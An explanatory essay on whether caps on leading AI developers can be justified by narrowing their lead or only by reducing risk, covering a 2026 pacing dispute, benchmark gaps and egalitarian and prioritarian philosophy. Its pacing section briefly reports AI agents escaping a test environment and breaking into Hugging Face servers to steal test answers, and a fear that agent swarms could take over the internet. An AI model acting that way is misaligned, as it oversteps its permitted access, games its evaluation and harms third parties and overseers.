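# Can limits on leading AI developers be justified by narrowing their lead, or only by reducing risk?

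## What does it mean to limit a developer because of its lead?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. In 2026 the frontier developers are a handful of American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with several Chinese companies some months behind. Governments, critics and the companies themselves now propose limits on these developers. These limits are rules or voluntary steps that would keep a company's models less capable, by a given date, than the company could otherwise make them.

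Some people defend limits on a leading developer by arguing that the models are dangerous and that slower progress would make everyone safer. Others object to the lead, meaning how far one developer or country is ahead of another, and want a limit because it would narrow that lead. Both arguments can support the same rule, so they are easy to confuse, but they lead to different conclusions about how strict the rule should be and when it should end.

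### The 2026 dispute over pacing

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,386 signatures, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They worry that AI systems will soon do AI research on their own, and that capabilities will then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. They want the option to slow down, but they do not yet ask any company to do so, as Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

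In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan identify three claims in the request: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would carry serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to handle them. None of these claims is about who is ahead. The statement describes rivalry as an obstacle to slowing down, because competitive pressure discourages every company and country from doing so alone.

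Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had signed the statement, and on 12 September he went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that the industry has to slow down now, for two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. Its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of more capable agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

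The essay contains a plan in three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
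3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The first step makes it possible to check whether a limit is being followed, but only the second and third would limit anybody's capabilities. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on making models do what their developers intend. He did not think so in 2023, when others first proposed a pause, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

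So far this is an argument about risk. But the essay, which makes the best-known case for limiting the leading developers, also argues for keeping them in the lead. In a passage that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as the United States leads China, because beyond that point Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible", through chip controls and measures against copying. The New Indian Express, in *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, saw an unresolved tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at once. Washington could try to do both by slowing China more than it slows itself.

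Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's essay within days, as Sharma (2026) reported in *From AI race to AI brakes*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Other critics were suspicious of Amodei's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that its chief executive wants to regulate. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" (quoted in Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Both complaints would stand even if Amodei were right about every danger. Amodei has since proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

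### How large is the lead?

A lead can mean a difference in test scores. It can also mean the number of months since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best model today. Or it can mean a difference in computing power (compute), the stock of processors on which companies train and run their models. In 2026, these three measures give different results.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place at 169 in late October, with Google at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and the next month's *Epoch Brief* put it at 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Anthropic's lead over OpenAI had grown from zero to five points in under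 three weeks.

The faster progress is, the less time a given gap in scores represents. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a five-point gap equals a little over four months of progress. But Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by eight points and by four months on average. That implies a rate of two points a month, at which a five-point gap equals only two and a half months of progress.

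The order of the companies also depends on the test. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2, at its maximum-effort setting, scored 65 on a rival index from the firm Artificial Analysis in November, taking first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. One setting lower, the leading models tie at 62, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new model scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of multistep professional work, at a twentieth of the cost. A rule for "the leader" would have to specify the test, the setting and probably the date of the comparison.

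The gap between the United States and China is wider and more durable. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models. Yet the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) concluded that the gap between the two countries' top models had "closed almost completely", and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), from the Chinese state press, put the gap at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record.

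Some of this conflict comes from expressing gaps as percentages. A percentage depends on where a scale has its zero, and a capability scale has no natural zero. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, gives the Stanford gap in March as 39 points, or 2.7 percent, which implies scores of more than 1,400. On Epoch's index, the eight-point gap between open and closed models is about 5 percent of the top score and corresponds to four months. Anthropic's five-point lead over OpenAI in November was about 3 percent of the top score and corresponded to between two and a half and four and a half months. A gap of 3 percent can therefore correspond to a lag of several months.

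The measured gap depends on the test, though. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, whose analysis appears in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Tveit Ihle suspects that Chinese companies train their models to do well on the public tests, possibly without meaning to. The gap also varies by subject. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity than the four months Epoch reports for open-weight models in general.

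Sources even disagree on whether the lead is growing. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and saw the gap widening, while the Artificial Analysis index showed it holding steady. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute saw the gap narrowing, with China's leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Private tests are probably the better guide because a developer can't train for questions it has never seen, but an American agency has its own interest in the result.

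Release dates understate the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds about two months to its estimate of the lead.

Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American companies have roughly 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones. On past trends, an advantage of that size should produce a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is only six or seven months, probably because Chinese developers learn from the models just ahead of them. They train on those models' outputs (a technique called distillation),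 buy the same training data later at a lower price, and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after the way cyclists ride in another's slipstream. If the estimate is right, Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind on their own, and a limit on the American companies would also slow the supply of models to learn from.

Most of this evidence fits a lag of six to nine months in late 2026. How large a lead would be too large, or large enough, is a separate question. Some people in Washington want a bigger lead before the country slows down. When Qian asked them how large a lead would be enough, none seemed to have a clear answer.

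### Kinds of limit

A capability ceiling bars a developer from training or running a model above a set level of ability. A speed limit caps how fast capabilities may grow, as in Amodei's idea of an international cap on the rate of recursive self-improvement. A waiting period makes a developer stop before its next large training run, for a fixed time or until evaluators have finished their work. A release delay lets a developer build a model but postpones its public release. A chip control denies a company or country the processors it would need to go faster.

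A release delay fits poorly among these limits because it restricts what customers and competitors can access while the developer's own capabilities keep growing in private. ChinaTalk does not count it as pacing. A delay could even widen the actual capability gap, because followers would have fewer new models to learn from.

### Three justifications

One argument for these limits is that it is bad in itself for one party to be so far ahead of another, so narrowing the gap is an improvement apart from any other effects. This is the intrinsic form of a relative-position justification, a case for a limit that rests on changing the gap between parties.

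The instrumental form rests on the gap's effects. A large lead might, for example, give its holder power over everyone else or push trailing developers to cut corners on safety. On this view, narrowing the gap is worthwhile only to the extent that it prevents such effects.

An absolute justification depends on how safe or well off people are, regardless of which developer is ahead. The July signatories argue this way, as does Amodei when he explains why the industry should slow down.

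The instrumental and absolute justifications are similar because both concern what ultimately happens to people. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a single developer with no rivals. Someone with an absolute justification would want to limit that developer just as much if its models were equally dangerous, but someone with an instrumental justification objects to the effects of a gap between rivals, and here there would be no gap.

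The difference matters most when a limit is due to end. Suppose a government caps the leading developer at its current index score of 174, while the follower is at 160 and gains one point a month. When should the government lift the cap?

If the gap is bad in itself, the ceiling should be lifted after 14 months, when the follower draws level, regardless of what safety researchers have learned by then. If the gap is bad because it lets the leader dictate terms to others, and the leader loses that ability once the gap is down to five points, the ceiling can be lifted after nine months, or sooner if a law or treaty removes that ability while the gap is still wide. If only the level of risk matters, the ceiling should be lifted when evaluators conclude that a model above 174 would be safe enough, which might take three months or three years. The follower's score doesn't affect that date, though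 the follower may need its own ceiling when its models reach the dangerous level.

These answers differ more if the story changes slightly. If the follower stops improving at 165, someone who objects to the gap itself has a reason to keep the ceiling indefinitely, while the absolute case for it is unchanged. If the leader instead gives the follower a copy of its best model, the gap closes and the intrinsic reason for the ceiling disappears, but the danger remains and may well have grown, because two companies now hold the model.

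Moral arguments about inequality, however, concern how well people live, which index scores for models don't measure. A company can be seven months ahead while customers all over the world share the benefits, so that its lead produces little or no gap in how well people live. A simple example in which the lead does affect people's lives has three groups of equal size: the leader's people, the follower's people and everyone else. Their well-being is given invented scores of 10, 6 and 4, respectively, on a scale that allows comparison between groups.

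A limit on the leader changes these three numbers. Someone who objects to the gap in itself will look at the differences, which are 4 between the leader's people and the follower's and 2 between the follower's people and everyone else. Someone who objects to the gap's effects will ask whether the leader's position is part of the reason the other groups have only 6 and 4. Someone who justifies the limit in absolute terms will look at how each group fares and at the chance of a catastrophe that would lower all three numbers.

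## Is a smaller gap worth anything if nobody gains from it?

Suppose a government caps the leading developer, and the cap delays new medicines that only the leader's people would have received. Their well-being falls from 10 to 8, while the follower's people stay at 6 and everyone else stays at 4. The cap narrows the gap, but it makes nobody better off, gives nobody more power or protection, and leaves the chance of a catastrophe unchanged.

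Real caps are more complicated than this, and most would raise or lower the risk. But if a smaller gap is valuable in itself, it should be valuable even here, where the cap has no other benefit.

### The leveling-down objection

The best-known discussion of such cases is by the philosopher Derek Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, who starts from a principle that many people find attractive: "It is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others." Like the intrinsic case for a limit, this principle condemns inequality even where it has no effects at all. The argument against the principle goes like this:

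1. If inequality is bad in itself, then getting rid of it is in one way a change for the better, however that happens.
2. Inequality can disappear because the better off lose their advantages while nobody else gains. A natural disaster might do this by making everyone equally badly off.
3. So the disaster would be in one way a change for the better. It would also be in one way an improvement to blind everyone who can see, even if this did nothing for people who are already blind.
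4. But there is nothing good about either of these changes.
5. So inequality is not bad in itself.

This is the leveling-down objection, and the cap in the example has the same form as the disaster. Anyone who accepts the principle has to say that the move to 8/6/4 made things better in one way, even though some people lost their medicines and no one gained anything.

Most egalitarians care about well-being as well as equality, so they can agree that the cap would be a mistake because the lost medicines matter more than the narrower gap. To refute them, an opponent has to show that the narrower gap has no value at all.

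One of Parfit's own examples gives little support to a cap from which nobody gains. He imagines that nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic, and that the two halves of the world's population don't know about each other. One half has a well-being level of 100 and the other 200. Many people are inclined to say it would be better if everyone were at 145, even though average well-being would be lower and the inequality can't be having any effects. But the worse-off half would gain 45 points, and someone might favour the change simply because those people were badly off, without caring how they compare with anyone else.

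Parfit thought that the objection had great force but was not decisive. Much depends on which kind of egalitarian is facing it.

### Does it matter how the developer got ahead?

Parfit calls people telic egalitarians if they think unequal outcomes are bad, whatever caused them. Deontic egalitarians object to the way an inequality came about when somebody has produced it unjustly. If some people are born healthier than others and no one could have prevented it, a telic egalitarian may still think this is bad, while a deontic egalitarian sees no injustice.

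According to Parfit, the leveling-down objection applies only to the telic view, which holds that equality makes an outcome better. Deontic egalitarians don't hold that view, so they don't need to find anything good in a disaster that only brings the better-off down. Someone unjustly left behind may have a claim to be raised to the level of others without having a claim that others be brought down.

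A critic using the deontic view against a leading developer would have to show that the lead came from wrongdoing. Better research, luck or a larger budget wouldn't count. The critic might argue that the company took something it had no right to, or that a government favoured it unfairly. The critic would also have to say who was wronged and why a cap is the right remedy.

The United States' lead over China might seem easier to criticize as unjust, because American chip controls are a deliberate attempt to hold China back, and some deontic egalitarians are concerned with any inequality that people produce intentionally. But an intentional inequality isn't always unjust, and a critic would still need to show that people in China had a claim to the chips. On several of the deontic views that Parfit describes, they would have none, because people have claims to equal shares only against members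 of their own community or those they have worked with to produce something.

The idea of joint production poses more of a problem for domestic developers, because their models learn from text that millions of people wrote. Those writers could say they helped make the product and deserve a share of the proceeds. That may well justify paying them, but it is a poor reason for a cap, which would pay them nothing.

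A company that cheated should probably pay a penalty, compensate its victims and give up what it took, whether it is in first place or last. So its wrongdoing can justify a sanction, but its lead adds little to the case for one.

Some philosophers doubt that deontic egalitarians escape the objection so easily. In *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, O'Neill (2008) restated it as a claim about reasons for action: it would be absurd to think there is any reason to bring about equality if doing so makes everybody worse off. Someone who merely believes in treating people as equals can accept that claim, but someone who believes in a duty to promote equal shares can't, because that duty gives a reason to level down whenever the inequality was unjust. One could add a rule that the duty only requires leveling up, but O'Neill thinks the resulting view would barely be egalitarian. This seems right,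 and it means the critic of a leading developer must either accept that justice sometimes calls for making people worse off for no one's benefit or concede that it doesn't call for the cap.

Telic egalitarians can care about the history of a lead too. Larry Temkin (2003) argues in *Egalitarianism Defended* that equality is a kind of fairness, and that it is bad for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. On this view, deserved inequalities, if there are any, are not bad. A company might therefore say that it earned its lead, but that wouldn't show that the people in the example deserve their advantage. The leader's people are at 10 mostly because of where they were born, and the talents of a few thousand engineers don't make the rest of the population more deserving.

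### "Better in one way" and better overall

Telic egalitarians most often reply by accepting the conclusion and denying that it is absurd. They are pluralists, who think equality is one of several things that matter. *Equality's Demands Are Reasonable*, for example, defends the view that the right policies balance increasing people's well-being against distributing it equally. A pluralist can say that 8/6/4 is better than 10/6/4 in one way but worse overall. O'Neill calls this a definitive response to the objection.

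It does rescue egalitarians from having to support the cap. Whether it can ever help someone who wants to defend the cap depends on how much weight equality gets, and a little arithmetic helps here. Suppose the value of an outcome is the total of the three scores, minus some weight *w* times the sum of the gaps between the groups:

value = total well-being − *w* × sum of gaps

At 10/6/4 the total is 20, and the gaps of 4, 6 and 2 add up to 12. At 8/6/4 the total is 18, and the gaps of 2, 4 and 2 add up to 8. The cap makes things better overall only if 18 − 8*w* is greater than 20 − 12*w*, so *w* must be more than 0.5.

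If *w* is above 0.5, every gain to the best-off group makes the world worse, even when nobody else loses anything. This is because each point that group gains adds 1 to the total but 2 to the sum of the gaps, since there are two groups below it. Parfit calls people who accept such conclusions strong egalitarians. He calls people moderates if they think that a benefit to some people, when it is worse for no one, always outweighs the inequality it creates. In this example, a moderate must keep *w* below 0.5, and so must reject the cap. This is true whether the leader's people lose two points or half a point, because the loss of well-being and the gain in equality shrink together. Other measures of inequality would put the threshold elsewhere, but a moderate would always have to stay below it.

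Some philosophers think this makes moderate egalitarianism trivial. Parfit disagrees, because equality can still make a difference when one person's gain is another's loss. Suppose a different cap produced 8/6/5.5, perhaps because the developer had to spend part of its computing power on problems in poor countries. The total would fall from 20 to 19.5, but the gaps would add up to only 5. With *w* at 0.1, the value would rise from 18.8 to 19. The smaller gaps would outweigh the lower total, but only because the others gained 1.5 points between them.

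Another problem is that nobody knows how much weight to give equality. In *Is Equality (or Priority) Intrinsically Valuable?*, Hausman complains that egalitarians seem to pick whatever weights fit their intuitions about examples, and offer no principle for settling disagreements. If the weight is small enough, they will hardly ever disagree with utilitarians, who care only about total welfare. A politician who defends a cap partly for the sake of equality should therefore give the public some idea of how much equality counts in the decision.

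### Can a change be good if it is good for nobody?

Pluralism limits the damage from the objection but doesn't explain why there should be anything good about 8/6/4. Temkin makes the most ambitious attempt to defend that claim in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. He argues that the objection gets much of its force from a rarely stated assumption, which he calls the Slogan, that one situation can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone in some respect. If the Slogan were true, the inequality at 10/6/4 couldn't be bad in any way, since removing it helps no one. Temkin tries to show that the Slogan is false.

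In one of the counterexamples, adapted from Parfit, a generation can either have children now and use up natural resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. If it waits, different children will be born, and they will have much better lives than the children it would have had now. Using up the resources seems clearly worse. Yet it isn't worse for the parents, who live better, or for the children born now, who would otherwise never have existed. The other children will never exist to be harmed. So one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anyone.

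The example is a strong objection to the Slogan, but it gives little support to the cap. One can repair the Slogan by comparing how well people fare in each outcome, whoever they are. Under the repaired version, conserving resources is better because the next generation lives better. But there is still no reason to prefer 8/6/4, where the same people exist as before and some of them live worse.

Temkin's other main counterexample is harder to answer. It describes an afterlife in which the most vicious murderers fare better than the saints, though the saints are no worse off than they would have been if the murderers had got what they deserved. Most people would say something is wrong with this arrangement, although it harms no one.

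John Broome, an economist and philosopher, replied that the arrangement does harm the saints, because suffering an injustice is bad for them. Temkin finds this unconvincing. The saints might live in a separate heaven and know nothing about the murderers, or they might know and be happy for them. And if there were no saints, it would still seem unjust for the murderers to flourish, but it would be very strange to say that flourishing was bad for the murderers.

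If Broome were right about inequality as well as injustice, being further behind would itself harm the people at 6 and 4. Narrowing the gap would then benefit them, and the scores after the cap should be something like 8/6.1/4.1. Because they would gain, the cap would not be a case of leveling down, and the objection would fail. But one would still have to show that people are harmed by a gap that they never notice and that changes nothing else in their lives.

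An opponent can also admit that desert is an exception and keep the Slogan for everything else. Temkin asks why desert should be the only exception. If it can matter that people get what they deserve, apart from any effect on their well-being, then perhaps fairness between people can matter in the same way. The question is reasonable, but it doesn't show that equality is another exception.

Temkin's best example for valuing equality in itself involves rare berries that make a few people immortal. A mortal child asks why she has to die when her friend Katie doesn't. Her life is no shorter than it was before anyone found the berries, yet Temkin thinks she is right to call this unfair. He doesn't conclude that it would be better if nobody had eaten them, and says he is glad not to face that decision.

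An advanced AI system might produce something like the berries. If the leader's models found a treatment that added decades to people's lives, and only the leader's people could have it, the charge of unfairness would be hard to dismiss. But the natural response would be to share the treatment. The berries in the story are too rare to share, but a drug can usually be made in larger quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on equality similarly argues that there are nearly always better ways to reduce an inequality than leveling down, such as having sighted people help the blind. So even someone who finds the berries persuasive has a reason to try spreading the benefits of AI before trying to prevent them.

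Temkin's argument also leaves the objection with some support. Parfit thought the Slogan was less plausible than the objection and couldn't strengthen it. Someone can therefore give up the Slogan and still find it absurd that blinding the sighted would be an improvement in any way. Temkin considers this just an insistent denial. Hausman, who sees no intrinsic value in equality, thinks the two sides are at a standoff, because people who already care about distribution will accept that leveling down is good in some way, while others will find that incredible.

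Temkin and Hausman disagree even about simple cases of bad luck. In one of Temkin's examples, a falling tree limb injures a man out for a walk, and Temkin thinks the man's situation is unfair compared with that of people no tree has hit. Hausman imagines a tree falling on two hikers and calls them unfortunate, but says that nobody has wronged them and that they have no complaint of justice. For Hausman, calling such a situation "comparatively unfair" may just be another way of calling it unequal, in which case it can't explain why inequality is bad. Whether the people at 4 have a complaint about the people at 10, apart from needing more than they have, depends on whether Temkin or Hausman is right.

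### Equality only where somebody benefits

Conditional egalitarians try to avoid the objection by holding that equality is valuable in itself, but only when it benefits at least one person. This gives the result most people want in the example. The cap benefits no one, so the smaller gap has no value. A transfer from the leader's people to everyone else could be worth more than the benefit it brings, because it also increases equality.

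Nils Holtug criticised this view in *A Note on Conditional Egalitarianism* (2007). One of the arguments is that it violates transitivity, the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The numbers in the example are enough to produce the problem:

| Step | Change in the scores | Who gains | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10/6/4 becomes 10/5/5 | everyone else | falls from 12 to 10 |
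| Two | 10/5/5 becomes 8/6/4 | the follower's people | falls from 10 to 8 |
| Both together | 10/6/4 becomes 8/6/4 | nobody | falls from 12 to 8 |

Each step reduces inequality and benefits someone, so a conditional egalitarian should say that each is an improvement in terms of equality. By transitivity, the two steps together should also be an improvement. But together they amount to the original cap, which benefits nobody and which conditional egalitarianism was designed to reject.

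Holtug also argued that there is no plausible explanation of why equality would have to benefit someone before it had any value of its own. Without an explanation, the condition looks ad hoc. It also has an odd consequence, because a slight gain to one person is enough to meet it. If the cap happened to raise everyone else from 4 to 4.01, the entire narrowing of the gap would count in the cap's favour, including the two points that the leader's people lost for nothing.

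Philosophers are still working on the definition. A forthcoming paper, *Positional conditional egalitarianism*, finds inconsistencies in a version Holtug proposed and offers another that puts more emphasis on impartiality. Even if one of these versions succeeds, it won't support a limit that helps nobody, because the condition is meant to rule out such support.

### Whose equality is it?

The lead that critics complain about is between companies, which have no well-being of their own. When a company does badly, its workers, owners and customers may suffer. The theories of equality discussed here are all concerned with people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) explains that egalitarians who care about distribution want individuals to have equal shares of some good, and that they usually start from the idea that all humans have equal moral worth. That idea does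 not extend to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

Temkin remarks that egalitarians needn't object to there being more roaches than whales. Anthropic's five-point lead over OpenAI on the Epoch Capabilities Index is the same kind of inequality until it affects how somebody's life goes, and until then even the strongest telic egalitarian has no reason to want the two companies to be level.

Even if we compare the companies' shareholders instead of the companies themselves, one company's lead shows very little about which shareholders are better off. If pension funds own most of the leader and a few billionaires own most of the follower, holding back the leader would probably make people less equal. Some investors own shares in both. Many egalitarians also think that people should be compensated for bad luck they couldn't avoid, but not for the results of gambles they chose to take, and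 buying shares in the company that fell behind is clearly a chosen gamble.

Citizens are better candidates, since people don't choose where they are born. Thomas Nagel and others hold that distributive justice applies only among members of the same state, which would exclude a gap between Americans and Chinese people. The encyclopedia's entry on equality finds no good reason to assume that limit from the start. But even if equality applies across borders, the gap between two developers is a bad measure of inequality between their countries' citizens, for two reasons.

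National averages hide what happens to individuals. Suppose the leader's people average 10 because half of them are at 16 and half are at 4. A cap that hurt only the poorer half, say by delaying cheap medical advice, might lower them to 0 and leave the richer half at 16. The average would fall to 8, and the gap between the two countries would narrow as in the original example. But inequality within the leading country would grow, and its poorest people would be worse off than anybody else in the world. The encyclopedia raises the question of whether inequality between groups matters in itself or only because of how their members fare. In this case, it is hard to see what value there is in narrowing the gap between the averages.

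Second, most of the world lives in neither country. If the follower caught up completely and its people also rose to 10, the scores would go from 10/6/4 to 10/10/4. The gap between the two leading groups would be gone, but the gaps between all three groups would still add up to 12. The follower's people would gain a great deal, which is a good reason to welcome the change, but everyone else would now be far behind two groups instead of one.

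States have no well-being either, and treating each state as a single unit would give a citizen of a small country far more weight than a citizen of a large one. But states can have more or less standing and power. O'Neill argues that egalitarians should object to inequality because it leads to domination, servility and stigma, and that it can do so across borders as well as within them. On that view, a seven-month lead matters if one country can use it to dominate another, but it wouldn't matter between two populations that could never affect each other.

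## What does giving priority to the worse off imply for a cap on the leader?

Someone who sees nothing good in leveling down can still think a benefit matters more when it goes to a person at 4 than to a person at 10. Parfit called this the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Philosophers call its supporters prioritarians.

Unlike egalitarians, prioritarians don't compare people with each other. In Parfit's analogy, people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and in a sense that is because they are higher up than others, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Similarly, a benefit to someone at a welfare level of 4 matters just as much whether the leader's people are at 10, at 100 or don't exist.

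Prioritarians therefore have no objection to a lead as such. If they support a cap, their justification is an absolute one.

### The formula

Adler and Holtug (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, define the view as one that ranks outcomes by this sum:

value = *f*(*w*₁) + *f*(*w*₂) + … + *f*(*w*ₙ)

Here *w* is each person's well-being, and *f* is strictly increasing and strictly concave. Any gain to anyone therefore adds to the sum, but each further point a person gains adds less than the one before. If *f* is the square root, for example, raising someone from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the sum, while raising someone from 9 to 10 adds about 0.16.

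The three groups in the example are equal in size, so we can treat each as one person. At 10/6/4, the sum of the square roots is 7.61. The cap that only lowers the leader's people to 8 reduces the sum to 7.28. Any other increasing *f* would also give a lower sum, because one term falls and none rises. The formula doesn't include the gaps between people, so prioritarians avoid the leveling-down objection.

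They can still support a cap that takes more from the leader's people than it gives everyone else. The cap that produced 8/6/5.5 took two points from the leader's people and gave everyone else only 1.5, but it slightly raised the sum of the square roots, from 7.61 to 7.62. With this *f*, the cap is an improvement as long as everyone else gains at least 1.45 points.

The follower's people are at 6 with or without this cap, so a prioritarian, unlike an egalitarian, can leave them out of the comparison. The formula also counts only the pattern of well-being, not who is at which level, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* explains. It therefore makes no difference whether the people at 10 are American or Chinese.

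The formula doesn't settle how much priority the worse off should get. In Thomas Nagel's example, a family can move to a city, where a disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where a healthy child would flourish. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the disabled child. Parfit puts the healthy and the disabled child's well-being at 20 and 10 in the city, and at 25 and 9 in the suburb. If we add the square roots of these numbers, the suburb scores higher, at 8 against 7.63. Favouring the city takes a function that curves more sharply, such as −1/*w*, and even then the city scores only slightly higher, at −0.150 against −0.151. Hausman's complaint that egalitarians choose their weights to fit their intuitions applies to prioritarians too.

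### Two ways to handle risk

Most arguments for a cap are about the chance of a catastrophe, so a prioritarian has to decide when to apply *f*. Ex post prioritarians apply it to how people actually fare in each possible outcome, and then average the results by probability. Ex ante prioritarians first work out each person's expected well-being, meaning the average over all the outcomes, and apply *f* to that:

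ex post value = sum over people of the expected value of *f*(*w*)

ex ante value = sum over people of *f*(expected value of *w*)

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance, without a cap, of a catastrophe that puts everybody at 0. The cap cuts that chance to 5 percent but lowers the leader's people from 10 to 8 if there is no catastrophe. These numbers are invented, and how much one developer's restraint would lower the risk is a separate question.

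| | No cap | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being without a catastrophe | 10/6/4 | 8/6/4 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 10% | 5% |
| Expected well-being of each group | 9/5.4/3.6 | 7.6/5.7/3.8 |
| Total expected well-being | 18.0 | 17.1 |
| Ex ante priority | 7.22 | 7.09 |
| Ex post priority | 6.85 | 6.91 |

Each ex ante figure is the sum of the square roots of the expected levels, which is 3.000 + 2.324 + 1.897 without the cap. Each ex post figure is the sum of the square roots of the levels reached if there is no catastrophe, multiplied by the chance of avoiding one. This gives 0.9 × 7.612 without the cap, where the levels are 10/6/4, and 0.95 × 7.278 with it, where they are 8/6/4.

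A utilitarian would reject the cap because the leader's people lose 1.4 expected points while the other two groups gain only 0.3 and 0.2. An ex ante prioritarian would also reject it. On this view, a point for the other groups counts about one and a half times as much as a point for the leader's people, but the leader's people lose nearly three times as much as the other groups gain combined.

The ex post prioritarian supports the cap because the square root is steepest near 0. Raising someone from 0 to 4 adds 2 to the sum, while raising someone from 8 to 10 adds only 0.33. The lower risk adds 0.05 × 7.278, or about 0.36, to the expected sum, and the two points that the leader's people give up subtract 0.9 × 0.334, or about 0.30. The ex ante calculation does not capture this because it averages the zeros into each person's expected level, so someone with a one-in-ten chance of having nothing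 can still have a high expected level of 9.

The verdicts also depend on the size of the worst-off group. If everyone else is *n* times as large a group as each of the other two, the cap raises total expected well-being when *n* is above 5.5, ex ante priority when *n* is above about 3.5, and ex post priority when *n* is above about 0.4. A larger worst-off group favors the cap because each extra person at 4 gains from the lower risk and loses nothing from the cap.

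If the leader's people are Americans and the follower's are Chinese, the actual ratio of the leader's population to the follower's to the rest of the world's is roughly 1 to 4 to 19, and the cap is clearly better under all three theories. The choice between the theories therefore matters less than the assumption that the cap makes no one outside the leading country worse off.

The ex post result also depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If it left people at 1 instead of 0, the ex post figures for the equal groups would be 7.15 without the cap and 7.06 with it, so the cap would do worse. The cap does better only if the catastrophe leaves people below about 0.18. Anyone who relies on this argument needs to know quite precisely how bad the catastrophe would be and how to compare it with an ordinary life.

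### Who are the worse off?

A prioritarian supports the cap because the catastrophe would leave everybody at 0, including the people who would otherwise have been at 10, and outcomes that bad get extra weight. This support isn't for the sake of the poor in particular. The ex post value of the lower risk is greatest for the leader's people, at 0.14, compared with 0.12 for the follower's people and 0.10 for everyone else, because the leader's people have the most to lose.

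Poor and sick people may have a special interest in faster AI, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers only people who are alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Suppose people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), if it goes well, would bring medicine that extends this to 1,400 years. Then launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400).

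Bostrom then asks when to launch, given that waiting makes AI safer. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain, and many of the old and sick won't live long enough to benefit from a later, safer launch. Giving their interests extra weight therefore favours an earlier date. Populations in poor countries are younger, but Bostrom thinks people there still have fewer years left on average.

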